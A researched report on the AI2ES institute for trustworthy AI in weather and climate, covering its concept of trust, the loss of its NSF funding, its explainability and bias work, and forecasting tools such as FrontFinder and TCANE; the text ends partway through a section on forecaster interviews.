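# The influence of AI2ES on trustworthy environmental AI, and how its idea of trust compares with frontier AI safety

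## What was AI2ES, and what did it mean by "trustworthy"?

The AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography (AI2ES) was a research consortium based at the University of Oklahoma. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) founded it in 2020 with about $20 million over five years. Its researchers developed machine learning models for hazards such as hail, tornadoes, coastal fog and hurricanes, and studied why forecasters do or don't rely on such models. In 2025 NSF declined to fund a second five years.

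AI2ES was not a frontier AI safety organisation. Its programme did not cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and can act as agents, of which frontier models are the most capable. Nor did it cover alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The institute and frontier AI safety mainly shared the word "trustworthy". Many of the governments, companies and researchers who call for trustworthy AI mean a system with certain properties, whereas the AI2ES researchers came to treat trustworthiness as a judgement that the user makes about the system, which can change with the situation.

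### Founding, partners and programme

AI2ES was one of five institutes that NSF announced together in August 2020, at a total cost of more than $100 million, as the University of Oklahoma reported in *OU Receives $20 Million Grant* (2020). Amy McGovern, who holds posts in computer science and meteorology at the university, became the institute's director. The emphasis on trust came from the federal government. *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2019 plan by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body. The plan called for trustworthy AI without defining the term. NSF then made trustworthy AI one of six priority themes in its call for institutes. The Oklahoma team answered that call and so had to work out for itself what the term meant.

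McGovern counts seven universities, but *NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI* (McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) lists founding team members from six universities (Oklahoma, Washington, Colorado State, North Carolina State, Albany and Texas A&M–Corpus Christi) and one community college, Del Mar College in Texas. The institute also involved the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, the federal weather agency NOAA, Google, and The Weather Company, then an IBM business.

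The programme combined AI, environmental science, and risk communication, the study of how people perceive and communicate about dangers. It first tried this combination on thunderstorms. Meteorologists and AI researchers built models to predict tornadoes and hail. Risk communication researchers interviewed forecasters and emergency managers about these products and recorded how the interviewees' trust varied with a model's performance, its display, and the chance to question its output. The answers were meant to guide the next round of model development. The programme followed the same pattern in its work on winter weather, tropical cyclones, coastal oceanography, and prediction from a few weeks to a season ahead.

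Some of the institute's technical work directly addressed trust. Explainable AI methods try to show which inputs led a model to its output, often as a map of the image regions that mattered most. McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues report in *AI2ES* (2024) that different methods produce very different maps, and that developers usually interpret the maps by eye. Members of the institute therefore built artificial test problems with known correct explanations so that they could score the methods. They also worked on uncertainty quantification, which attaches a probability distribution or an error range to a prediction.

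### Forecasters and their guidance

Three organisations recur in the institute's history. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is the US agency that monitors the climate and forecasts the weather. NOAA's National Weather Service (NWS) issues the country's public forecasts and warnings. The American Meteorological Society (AMS) is the field's scientific and professional society and publishes many of the journals in which AI2ES researchers reported their results.

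NWS forecasters treat computer model output as guidance, which they consult before issuing a forecast or a warning. For decades, most of this guidance has come from numerical weather prediction, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a grid. AI weather models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, instead learn from past weather data to predict the atmosphere's next state, and they run far faster.

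Bostrom and colleagues describe how a forecaster uses guidance when severe thunderstorms threaten. The forecaster compares several models' predictions of the same quantity, along with ensembles, which are sets of runs that show a range of outcomes. The forecaster then examines the ingredients of a storm, such as the energy available to rising air and the change of wind with height, and how they develop from hour to hour. New radar, satellite and model data arrive at intervals of minutes to hours. The forecaster has to weigh all this and issue a watch or a warning in time, while also meeting the deadlines that federal policy sets for other products. A new AI product is one more source among many, and the forecaster may have little time to examine it.

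Researchers and forecasters can try such a product in a testbed, a NOAA programme that imitates working conditions, before it becomes operational (part of the agency's routine official work). They can also verify it by scoring its forecasts against the weather that followed. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that either step settles the question of trust. Testbeds leave out some of the pressures of a real shift, and what researchers learn about trust in one setting may not apply in another.

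### From a workshop to a definition

The institute's account of trust began with an online workshop in August 2022 that brought together 30 social, psychological, geophysical and computational scientists. Some of the AI modellers arrived assuming that a trustworthy model was one with high performance and reliability. Bostrom and colleagues rejected that view in their 2023 review, which came out of the workshop. The evidence they collected from psychology, risk research and studies of automation indicates that performance is only one influence on trust, and that how much it matters depends on the situation.

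They treat trust as arising between a person and a system and changing as the two interact. Five kinds of circumstance can affect it: the user's expertise and biases, the people who made the model, the complexity of the problem and of the model, the time available, and the other information at hand. Past experience also affects trust. The limited research on AI that works unseen inside other products suggests that errors reduce trust sharply and that rebuilding it is slow. On this view, developers must therefore keep working on trust after they deliver a model, by maintaining both the model and their relations with its users.

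The word "trust" is a difficulty throughout the review. One school of risk research defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another because the other seems to have similar intentions or values, and confidence as a belief, based on experience or evidence, that events will turn out as expected. Siegrist, one of the researchers behind that distinction, concludes that "trust" is the wrong word for reliance on technology. Bostrom and colleagues keep the word but use the distinction. They point out that a forecaster can trust a type of AI guidance because it is often skilful in one kind of weather, and still have low confidence in a particular prediction it makes in another.

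Trust can also pass along a chain of people. In their example from wildland firefighting, a meteorologist at the scene interprets a fire weather model for an analyst. The analyst judges how the fire will behave and tells a supervisor, who directs the crews. The meteorologist's experience with the model affects how much everyone later in the chain relies on it, although the crews may never see the model's output.

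This is hard to reconcile with most policy on trustworthy AI, which lists the properties a system should have. Under the 2019 federal plan, AI should be safe, secure, reliable, resilient, explainable and transparent, and should preserve privacy and avoid inappropriate bias. The US standards institute NIST took a similar approach in its 2023 risk management framework, whose criteria include explainability and interpretability. Such lists treat trustworthiness as a property of the system that an assessor can in principle measure and compare with a user's trust. Researchers call the user's trust calibrated if it matches the measured trustworthiness. If it is higher or lower, the user is over-trusting or under-trusting.

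Bostrom and colleagues accept that standards are useful but argue that they only partly determine what people trust, because trust involves feeling as well as assessment, and because a level of performance that is harmless in one decision may be unacceptable in another. They also object to a passage in the 2019 plan that told operators to take the time to train on a system and learn its limits. They think it ignores the conditions in which operators work and shifts part of the burden from designers to users. They do not resolve the conflict between calibrating trust to a standard and treating it as subjective, and call reconciling the two a work in progress. They do suggest that when users distrust a system that meets the standard, their distrust may show what the standard has left out.

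The institute's next major paper on the subject, *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2025), reviewed research on trust between people, trust in automation, and trust and risk. It concluded that trustworthiness in practice is perceptual, meaning that the user assesses whether, when and how far a model's output deserves trust, even if the developers have followed every standard for trustworthy AI. Trustworthiness also depends on context, so the same user may assess the same model differently when time is short or the stakes are high. Developers therefore cannot guarantee trustworthiness or build it entirely into a system.

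McGovern, in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, a set of slides from 2025, gives the two definitions in their clearest form. Trust is the degree to which someone relies on, or puts faith in, a person or thing in the presence of uncertainty. Trustworthiness is an assessment of whether, why or to what degree someone or something should be trusted. (An earlier version, in a footnote to the institute's 2024 overview, attributes the assessment to the "trustee". That must be a slip, since a trustee is the party who receives trust, and the sense requires the person who gives it.)

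Suppose the developers of a hail model have documented it, tested it for bias, given it explanations and error ranges, and verified it over several seasons. Under a NIST-style list of properties, the model may well count as trustworthy, and that status doesn't change from day to day. Under the AI2ES definition, whether the model is trustworthy can't be settled until someone uses it. A forecaster who has watched it through a season may trust it on a quiet afternoon but set it aside that evening, when a storm is near a city, there are minutes to decide, and the radar disagrees with the model. A colleague who first met the model that week may not consult it at all. The model's test scores are the same in all three cases. McGovern and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch between developers and users to the long-standing one between experts and the public over the risks of nuclear power.

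In their 2022 paper, McGovern and colleagues aimed to increase trust "when warranted", and held that modellers have a duty to inform users about what a model is doing. They described AI as manipulative if it convinces users without informing them. For example, generative models that produce simulated satellite or radar-like imagery can draw fine detail that looks realistic but is less accurate than it appears, so a forecaster may place too much confidence in it. The institute also still used lists, such as its classification of bias in environmental AI, which followed NIST's more general one. It is harder to say whether a definition that depends on the user's judgement can work when users judge badly, and this question matters most for the comparison with general-purpose AI.

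### The end of the NSF grant

NSF told McGovern in 2025 that it would not renew the award. The institute had been expecting another $20 million over five years. Riddle writes in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*, an October 2025 report for the broadcaster NPR, that McGovern opened the email in June. According to an NBC News story of September 4, which the forum user BumRushDaShow (2025) reposted as *White House cuts to science funding threaten AI weather forecasting institute*, NSF informed the institute "last month", which would be August. Both reports rely on McGovern, and neither explains the difference in dates.

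NSF gave no reason for ending the funding. In a statement for FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, the agency praised its first group of AI institutes and added: "Additional award actions remain possible, subject to appropriations." The White House Office of Management and Budget told NPR that the programme had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". Kevin Johnson, who had recently left a job at NSF, told Riddle that he did not know why the agency had dropped this particular programme, but that the decision looked like preparation for a smaller budget. The president had proposed cutting NSF's funds by more than half, and programme officers had already begun to hold back.

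The budget office's description fits the institute's work poorly. Most of the applications its researchers set out in 2022 concerned hazards hours or days away, and the longest-range one looked a season ahead. AI2ES did have "climate" in its name, and its researchers wrote about resilience to climate change and environmental justice. Johnson's explanation is plausible, but general thrift does not explain the choice of AI2ES. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million, with money from Capital One and Intel, for five AI institutes and a central hub. Three of those institutes were among the five NSF had announced in August 2020. A fourth from the 2020 group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won renewal in June 2026, according to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software. That leaves AI2ES as the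 only one of the group without a second award. Renewal involved competition and outside review, and the reviewers' opinion of the AI2ES proposal is not public, so an ordinary scientific rejection also remains possible.

McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES". She argued that a large grant gets people at different universities to work together who otherwise would not, and that small awards to one or two researchers cannot replace it. She also feared for the training of students. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who had retired from NOAA after about 35 years, broke the news on his blog, Balanced Weather, in *NSF terminates funding for its main meteorology focused AI institute*. He told FedScoop that NOAA would struggle to set up anything similar itself and might depend more on private companies.

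NSF allowed AI2ES a one-year no-cost extension, which gives a project more time to spend its existing grant but no new money. As of September 6, 2026, a Granted post still described the institute as using up the extension and preparing to close, but this is weak evidence because the post's quotations about the institute all date from 2025. By McGovern's timetable, the extension would have run out in the second half of 2026. There is no firm public evidence of a replacement grant or a formal closing date. As of December 2026, AI2ES has most likely either ended as an NSF-funded institute or entered its last weeks.

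By 2025 McGovern was also advising Brightband, a company that develops AI weather forecasting tools. Several of the researchers behind the definition of trustworthiness worked at NCAR. AIP's *The Week of March 23, 2026* (2026) reported that NCAR's operator had sued NSF and the White House that month over plans to dismantle the centre.

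## How far did researchers and the American Meteorological Society take up its work?

Researchers have steadily cited the institute's papers on ethics and trust since 2022, but there are few visible cases of people outside AI2ES using its methods. Within the AMS, institute members published papers and gave talks. There is much less evidence that they changed how the society works.

### The citation record

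The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), which operates NCAR, publishes a research catalogue with citation counts from Scopus, a commercial index of academic journals. The catalogue includes six of the institute's papers. *Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence approaches* (2022), by McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff, Gagne and Bostrom, argues that AI can do harm with weather data, despite a belief that such data are too objective for this. A paper by McGovern and colleagues introduced the institute in July 2022. The other four are the two trust papers, by Bostrom and colleagues and by Wirz and colleagues; a classification of bias, *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences* (2024); and an interview study, *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024).

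| Paper | Published | Scopus citations | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why we need to focus on developing ethical, responsible, and trustworthy artificial intelligence approaches* | April 2022 | 76 | 5 March 2026 |
| Bostrom and colleagues, research agenda on trust | June 2024 (online 2023) | 60 | 24 November 2026 |
| McGovern and colleagues, introduction to the institute | July 2022 | 17 | 18 March 2026 |
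| *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences* | March 2024 | 12 | 17 April 2026 |
| Wirz and colleagues, review of trustworthiness | May 2025 | 7 | 25 May 2026 |
| *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* | 2024 | 5 | 15 April 2026 |

Two papers account for 136 of the 177 citations, and each has gained roughly 20 a year. Both argue for a way of developing AI and offer no model or dataset for others to reuse. Authors often cite such papers in an introduction to support a general point, so the totals are weak evidence that anyone changed their practice.

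The totals also don't separate environmental scientists from AI researchers, but most of the readers are probably environmental scientists. Only the review by Wirz and colleagues appeared in a general AI journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, and it had seven citations after a year. The follow-up work that is easiest to find comes from Earth scientists.

Some of the citations come from the institute itself, whose 2024 overview cites five of the six papers. The research agenda on trust has 28 authors at 17 institutions, any of whom may have cited it since. There is also no comparison group, such as similar researchers working on environmental AI without an institute, so nobody can say how many of these papers would have appeared anyway.

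### Scoring explanations against a known answer

No comparable counts are available for the explainability benchmarks, which may be the institute's most reusable product. They test attribution methods, which explain a prediction by giving each input a score for its part in it. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap, and judging a heatmap by eye is a weak test. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) point out in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience* that a heatmap highlighting a cat's ears may please a human viewer without showing that the network used the ears to recognise the cat.

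They therefore built a prediction problem whose correct explanation they knew in advance. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells, and gave the cells the same correlations as in real monthly observations. The value in each cell is an anomaly, the difference from the normal temperature for the season. They then calculated a made-up regional climate variable from each map by adding up one contribution per cell:

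F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

Each function C is a bent line made of several straight pieces, so the whole system is nonlinear. Each function is also zero when the anomaly is zero. Because the contributions add up, the correct attribution for cell *i* is Cᵢ(Xᵢ), and nobody has to judge it by eye.

The team trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps and kept 100,000 for testing. The network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the test data, compared with 65% for a linear model. This meant it had learned something very close to the true function, so the true attributions were a fair standard for judging explanations of the network. The team then ran several popular explanation methods and correlated each heatmap with the true attributions.

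The simplest method, Gradient, had an average correlation near zero. It measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly, which differs from how much the input contributed. A cell where the sea is exactly at its normal temperature contributes zero by construction, but Gradient will still mark it as important if the response is steep there. Four other methods averaged about 0.8. One of them, Input × Gradient, multiplies the slope by the anomaly, so it scores that cell zero. Another common method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, mixed up positive and negative contributions. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction when the Atlantic was lowering it.

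These scores apply to a fairly easy case because the test function has no interactions, whereas in real weather the effect of one variable can depend on another. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the best methods might do worse on problems with interactions, or with other kinds of network. They extended the approach to convolutional networks, which are designed for images, in *Investigating the Fidelity of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022). They also released their data as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022), so that anyone can train a model on it and score an explanation method.

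Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used the same framework to test whether correlated data make heatmaps less reliable. Neighbouring points on a weather map usually have similar values, so a network can often use one in place of another. The researchers made datasets with increasingly strong correlations, trained several networks on each, and compared the heatmaps. When correlation was strong, the heatmaps varied much more between networks, even when the networks predicted about equally well. The results suggest this happened mainly because the networks had learned different patterns for the same task. A heatmap may therefore describe one network accurately but still mislead a scientist who wants to learn about the atmosphere.

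They recommend that developers train several networks and treat disagreement between the networks' explanations as a warning. They also suggest scoring patches of the map, called superpixels, instead of single cells, which made the explanations much more consistent. The choice of patch matters, because an earlier study of FogNet, a coastal fog model, had found that explanations at different scales could give opposite accounts of what the model was doing.

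This work is useful, but in it the institute was building on its own research. The 2025 study's five authors all list AI2ES as an affiliation, and two of them created the original benchmark. AI2ES can claim only part of the credit for that benchmark, because the original paper's main funding came from a different NSF grant and only Ebert-Uphoff acknowledged the AI2ES award. Outside groups are working on the same problem. In *Evaluating explainable AI Methods for geoscientific regression*, Higgs, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods with a small chaotic model, though this alone doesn't show that they drew on AI2ES.

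A hurricane study in NSF's public list of papers from the award shows how explanations can help a forecaster or developer. The researchers tested whether a network given full satellite images predicts rapid intensification better than one given a few summary numbers. The images helped only slightly, and explanation methods suggested this was because the network mostly relied on image features that the summary numbers already described well.

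### A classification of bias

McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Categorizing Bias in AI/ML for Earth Sciences*, adapted a general classification from NIST to the way people build weather and climate models. They sort biases into four groups, which follow the development of a model:

- **Systemic and structural bias** comes from society and institutions. The US National Hurricane Center has declared new tropical cyclones more often in daylight, possibly because forecasters rely on visible satellite images. A model trained on those records could learn the office's habits as if they were the weather's.
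- **Human bias** comes from the limits of attention and memory, and from the tendency to see patterns in sparse data.
- **Data bias** enters when developers select, interpret and process data. Flipping images is a standard way to enlarge a training set of photographs, but a flipped weather map may show winds that rotate the wrong way for their hemisphere.
- **Statistical and computational bias** arises in the choice of model, the way developers test it, and the use they make of it. For a rare event such as a tornado, a model can score high accuracy by almost never predicting one.

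The main addition for Earth science is a concept called physics bias. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a radar can't detect what is near the ground at a distance. Many counties in the southeastern United States have poor low-level coverage as a result. A tornado model that relies on the radar network could miss tornadoes there and still score well nationally.

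The researchers also ran a small experiment on data processing. They trained models to recognise rapidly intensifying cyclones, changing only how they compensated for the shortage of examples. The models had similar overall scores, but one that used artificial examples of these cyclones gave fewer false alarms and detected fewer of the real events. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss that trade-off.

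The classification is a broad checklist of things that can go wrong, counting both groupthink and radar geometry as bias. The paper that introduced it left remedies to a later paper and did not test whether developers who use the classification find more problems than those who don't. In at least one clear case of outside use, the podcast episode *A taxonomy of bias* (2025) turned the classification into its own checklist for developers. Ebert-Uphoff had also presented the wider argument for ethical environmental AI at a National Academies discussion of machine learning in Earth system science. That gave the institute a prominent audience, but it doesn't show that the audience acted on the argument.

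### Testing AI weather models

AI2ES funding also supported tests of models built by technology companies. GraphCast was the first widely known AI weather model to predict rain and snow, but its developers had done only limited checks of those forecasts. In a study listed by NSF, researchers compared GraphCast's precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States with those of the main American and European physics models. They ran GraphCast from each physics model's starting conditions and checked all the forecasts against two precipitation datasets.

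GraphCast had a lower average error than the physics models. It also generally did better at predicting whether precipitation would exceed a given amount, particularly for small amounts. But it predicted light precipitation over too large an area and heavy precipitation over far too small an area. The physics models produced a more realistic mixture of light and heavy events but tended to put them in the wrong place.

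This is partly because of how average error works. If a model predicts an intense storm slightly too late, the error counts twice, once for missing the storm when it happened and once for predicting a storm later, when there was none. A model that predicts light, spread-out rain can get a better score while being less useful for a flood warning. GraphCast dates from 2023, so the result does not necessarily hold for AI weather models in general.

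*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test into a public tool. The benchmark covers cases from 2020 to 2024 of heat waves, freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones, and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring floods. Each hazard has measures that matter to the people affected, such as the error in where a cyclone comes ashore or in the warmest overnight low of a heat wave, because people can't cool down when nights stay hot.

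Two design choices make it harder for a model to score well on the benchmark without forecasting well. Most evaluations compare forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model and is used to train many AI models. The benchmark uses weather stations, storm reports and recorded cyclone tracks where possible, but still relies on ERA5 for atmospheric rivers. It also includes marginal days for heat, cold and thunderstorms, because a model that always predicts extreme weather would do well on a test containing only extreme events.

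The first results are mixed. The researchers compared AI models, including GraphCast, with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, only ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, beat the physics model on the highest temperature at every lead time, and none beat it on the overnight low. The AI models located thunderstorm outbreaks better overall, but predicted too much severe weather on marginal days. They did well on most measures of atmospheric rivers in North America. For cyclones in the Eastern Hemisphere, their errors in wind speed at landfall were consistently larger than the physics model's.

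The paper acknowledges the AI2ES grant, but Brightband, a forecasting company that McGovern advises, supplied computing and storage and hosts the benchmark's code. Brightband makes AI forecasts, so it has an interest in how people judge them. The open code and the co-authors from ECMWF, NOAA and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology reduce that concern. It is too early to conclude much from other groups' adoption of the benchmark.

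### The American Meteorological Society

AI2ES members were prominent at the American Meteorological Society (AMS) meeting in Baltimore in early 2024. McGovern reported on the institute's third year in *2024 Update on the NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI* (2024). Three days later, David John Gagne of NCAR spoke about lessons from building real-time testbeds for AI2ES in the AMS session *Towards Operationalizing AI/ML Weather Forecast and Decision Support Products IV* (2024). NOAA staff chaired the session, which also included a talk on FrontFinder, the institute's model for detecting weather fronts, and one from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi on automating the move from research to operational use. The session was part of a conference series then holding its 14th meeting, so AI2ES was using an existing forum.

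The society's AI journal, *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*, published its first volume in 2022, two years after the institute began. Institute researchers' work in that volume included the convolutional benchmark and a paper by Barnes and colleagues on a network that classifies a weather pattern by its resemblance to past examples and by where on the map the resemblance occurs. The next volume included a comparison of six ways of expressing uncertainty with neural networks, as McGovern and colleagues describe in the 2024 overview.

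AI2ES may have encouraged the AMS to start the journal, but the timing is equally consistent with the society responding to a growing field. The AMS was already publishing AI research by the same people. In 2019 its *Bulletin* carried a paper by McGovern, Gagne and others on making machine learning models more transparent. Papers and talks show that institute members took part in the society's work, but they don't establish that AI2ES shaped the society's AI committee, summer schools or guidance.

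Researchers with AI2ES funding assessed a data policy that the AMS had already adopted. The society had begun to require every paper to state where readers could find its data, but did not require anyone to check that the data were accessible. The researchers examined the AI journal, *Monthly Weather Review* and two journals from other publishers. In the abstract listed by NSF, they report that about 75% of articles that produced data and had such a statement made at least some of the data open, compared with a third to a half in earlier studies of journals without the requirement. Authors shared code less often than data in three of the four journals, and about 15% of the statements with links had some obstacle to access. These findings support the AMS rule but also show its main weakness, the lack of a required check on access.

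### Students and the Del Mar College programme

The institute's effect on training is easier to see, especially in Corpus Christi, Texas. Del Mar College created an award in AI with five courses, including three new ones that covered AI in general and machine learning for mapping software. By the time of the 2024 overview by McGovern and colleagues, the college had taught three groups of students, two of which had graduated. Most of the graduates transferred to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, which had also hired seven Del Mar students as research assistants while they were still at the college. The college also ran summer camps to interest younger students, particularly girls from minority groups.

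Philippe Tissot, who co-led AI2ES at the university, told FedScoop in 2025 that the grant had supported roughly 50 undergraduate and graduate students there, ten of them from a community college. He said they had given more than 100 presentations as first authors and won 14 awards. Students gave 15 presentations at AMS conferences in 2023.

These figures come from the people who ran the programme and mostly count activity. They don't show how many students went on to work in AI or weather forecasting, or how many would have done so anyway. But the college and the university did set up new courses and paid posts under the grant, which created a route from Del Mar into university research. Tissot noted that Corpus Christi was the only university below the top US research tier to co-lead one of the first AI institutes. Large grants usually go to bigger universities, so this lost grant is harder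 to replace locally.

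## What changed in forecasting at NOAA and the National Weather Service?

The clearest effect of AI2ES on federal forecasting is FrontFinder, a model that helps NWS forecasters mark weather fronts. TCANE, a hurricane model that came partly from institute research, is still being tested. The institute also studied how forecasters judge AI guidance, though it is hard to show that these studies changed what NOAA does. The biggest change of 2025 and 2026, the introduction of AI weather models into daily forecasting, came mainly from NOAA's own modelling centre and Google DeepMind.

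### FrontFinder

Fronts, the boundaries between air masses of different density, are the leading cause of extreme precipitation in the United States. NWS forecasters draw them by hand, every three hours for North America and every six hours for a larger area that includes much of the North Pacific and North Atlantic. The work is laborious, and trained forecasters often draw different lines from the same data.

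In *FrontFinder AI*, Justin, McGovern and Allen describe a neural network that produces a first draft of a map of weather fronts. It takes ten variables, including temperature, humidity, wind and pressure, at five levels from the surface to roughly 1.5 kilometres up. For each grid cell, about 25 kilometres across, it outputs the probability of a cold, warm, stationary or occluded front, or of a dryline. An occluded front forms where a cold front catches up with a warm one, and a dryline separates moist air from dry air. The researchers trained the network on past weather data from ERA5 and the fronts that NOAA forecasters drew in 2008–2017 and 2020, then tested it on data from 2019.

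Only about 2% of the test cells over the contiguous United States contained a cold front, so simple accuracy would be a poor measure. The researchers instead used the critical success index, which ignores the cells that both the model and the forecasters left empty:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A detection counts as a hit if it lies within a set distance of a front that a forecaster drew. At 100 kilometres, FrontFinder found 80.2% of cold fronts, and 25.9% of its detections were false. If forecasters marked 1,000 cells, the model would find 802 and miss 198. About 280 of its roughly 1,082 detections would be false. The index is therefore 802 / (802 + 198 + 280), or about 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

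| Type of front | Found | False detections | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80.2% | 25.9% | 0.627 |
| Dryline | 78.6% | 24.8% | 0.624 |
| Occluded | 71.3% | 38.7% | 0.491 |
| Stationary | 74.0% | 45.4% | 0.458 |
| Warm | 67.3% | 46.4% | 0.426 |

These scores are for the contiguous United States at 100 kilometres, and they depend heavily on that distance. At 50 kilometres the cold-front index falls to 0.51.

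FrontFinder is particularly weak at detecting stationary fronts. Over the larger ocean area, more than half of the stationary fronts it detected were false, and the index was only 0.34. One likely reason is that its input covers a single moment, which doesn't show whether a front is moving. It also tends to mislabel parts of the intertropical convergence zone, the belt near the equator where the trade winds meet, as stationary fronts.

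The researchers checked whether FrontFinder relied on physically sensible inputs by shuffling one input at a time and measuring how many fronts it then missed. Temperature and the north–south wind mattered most for cold fronts. Moisture mattered most for drylines, as a meteorologist would expect. The researchers also examined FrontFinder's output for a storm that brought heavy snow and ice to South Dakota and Nebraska at Christmas 2023. It placed the occluded front with high confidence at first, but barely detected it a day later as the front wrapped around the centre of the storm.

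All these scores measure agreement with forecasters, who disagree among themselves. Some of the drylines counted as false may be real ones that forecasters used to leave off the map.

The Weather Prediction Center, the NWS office that draws the national maps, was using FrontFinder operationally by the time the paper appeared in January 2025. The Weather Company had adopted it to help draw fronts around the world up to five days ahead, although the model's first results in the Southern Hemisphere looked poor. Justin and colleagues were still waiting for feedback from the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters and had not measured whether the model made their maps faster to draw or more accurate. So there is good evidence that NOAA adopted the model, but little evidence of how much it helps. The institute has a strong claim to credit because its director is a co-author and its NSF award and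 a NOAA grant paid for the work.

AI2ES researchers in Corpus Christi also worked on forecasts of water temperature in the shallow lagoons of south Texas. When the water cools quickly, sea turtles can become too cold to swim, which biologists call cold-stunning. The forecasts give rescuers and boat operators time to prepare. This is a practical use of environmental AI, but it serves local wildlife managers and is not evidence of a change at the NWS.

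### TCANE and the uncertainty of hurricane forecasts

NOAA's National Hurricane Center issues maps of the chance that strong winds will reach each place within five days. The model behind them, which dates from 2006, generates 1,000 variations on the official forecast, using the centre's errors in track and intensity over the previous five years. Since 2011 it has also adjusted the track errors for disagreement between forecasting models, but with little effect. The "cone of uncertainty" is also based on past errors. For a given ocean basin and lead time, its circles stay the same size all season, whether a storm is easy or hard to predict.

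TCANE, short for Tropical Cyclone Artificial Neural-network Error, instead estimates the likely error of each individual forecast. Barnes, Barnes and DeMaria presented the method for intensity in *Sinh-arcsinh-normal distributions to add uncertainty to neural network regression tasks*. Their network has 12 inputs, including the predictions of four hurricane models, the storm's current strength, the sea temperature beneath it and its distance from land. It outputs a probability curve for the error in the four models' average, setting the curve's centre, its width and how far it leans to one side. The lean is useful because a storm may be much more likely to exceed the forecast than to fall short of it by the same amount.

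During training, the network tries to reduce this penalty:

L = −log p(y)

Here y is the error that occurred and p(y) is the height of the predicted curve at y. If the curve is narrow and in the wrong place, p(y) is small and the penalty is large. A very wide curve is low everywhere, so its penalty is also large. The penalty is lowest when the curve is only as wide as the situation warrants.

A forecast for Hurricane Michael in October 2018 shows what the curve can add. Rapid intensification means a rise of at least 55 knots in 48 hours, so Michael, with winds of 50 knots, had to reach 105. The predicted curve had 47% of its area above 105 knots, which meant a 47% chance of rapid intensification. Michael's winds reached 110 knots. One storm can't show that 47% was right, so the researchers also checked many forecasts together. If the curves are reliable, half of the actual outcomes should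 fall within the middle half of the curve. In one test of two-day forecasts for Pacific storms, 48% did. The network's single best estimate was less impressive. It could improve on the average of the four models at shorter lead times but struggled to do so at four and five days.

Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network*, applied the idea to a storm's position. Their network predicts an ellipse around the forecast location, which can be longer in one direction than another. In October 2016 it gave Hurricane Nicole much larger ellipses than Hurricane Matthew, which was in the same ocean at the time, and Nicole proved harder to forecast. They tested the method on the 2013 to 2023 seasons, excluding each test year from training. It described the errors better than the cone did for most forecasts. It did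 about as well as NOAA's physics ensemble while using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

A trial on new storms in 2024 gave similar results. *Applications of a Machine Learning Model for Estimating Tropical Cyclone Track* (DeMaria, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) found that TCANE's error ranges were mostly reliable but slightly too narrow. Errors tended to be larger for storms with wide predicted ranges.

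AI2ES deserves only part of the credit for TCANE. The institute helped pay for an early part of the research, and NOAA has paid for most of the work of turning it into a forecasting tool. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge support from AI2ES and a separate NSF award for the intensity method, which adapts a statistical technique from 1994. The track paper acknowledges only a NOAA grant. The team developed TCANE at the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), a Colorado State University centre that works with NOAA, and NOAA's hurricane testbed supported its evaluation.

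The most likely way for TCANE to enter operation is through a new version of the wind probability model. Hogsett and Santos, in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, say that the Hurricane Center is evaluating this version internally in 2026, plans a public experiment in 2027, and aims to make it operational in 2028. It would map winds at a resolution of 5 kilometres instead of 50. Hogsett and Santos use TCANE to illustrate uncertainty that varies from storm to storm, but they also show an alternative that draws on ensembles of weather models. The centre had not decided how to generate the 1,000 variations, so the final product may not use TCANE.

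### How forecasters judged AI guidance

Between October 2021 and July 2023, AI2ES researchers interviewed 29 NWS forecasters about prototype AI guidance, 16 of them on severe weather and 13 on coastal fog. They told 17 of the forecasters that the product used AI and did not tell the other 12, so they could look for an effect of the label. According to McGovern, the label did no harm and made some forecasters more interested, although they preferred the term "machine learning". With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

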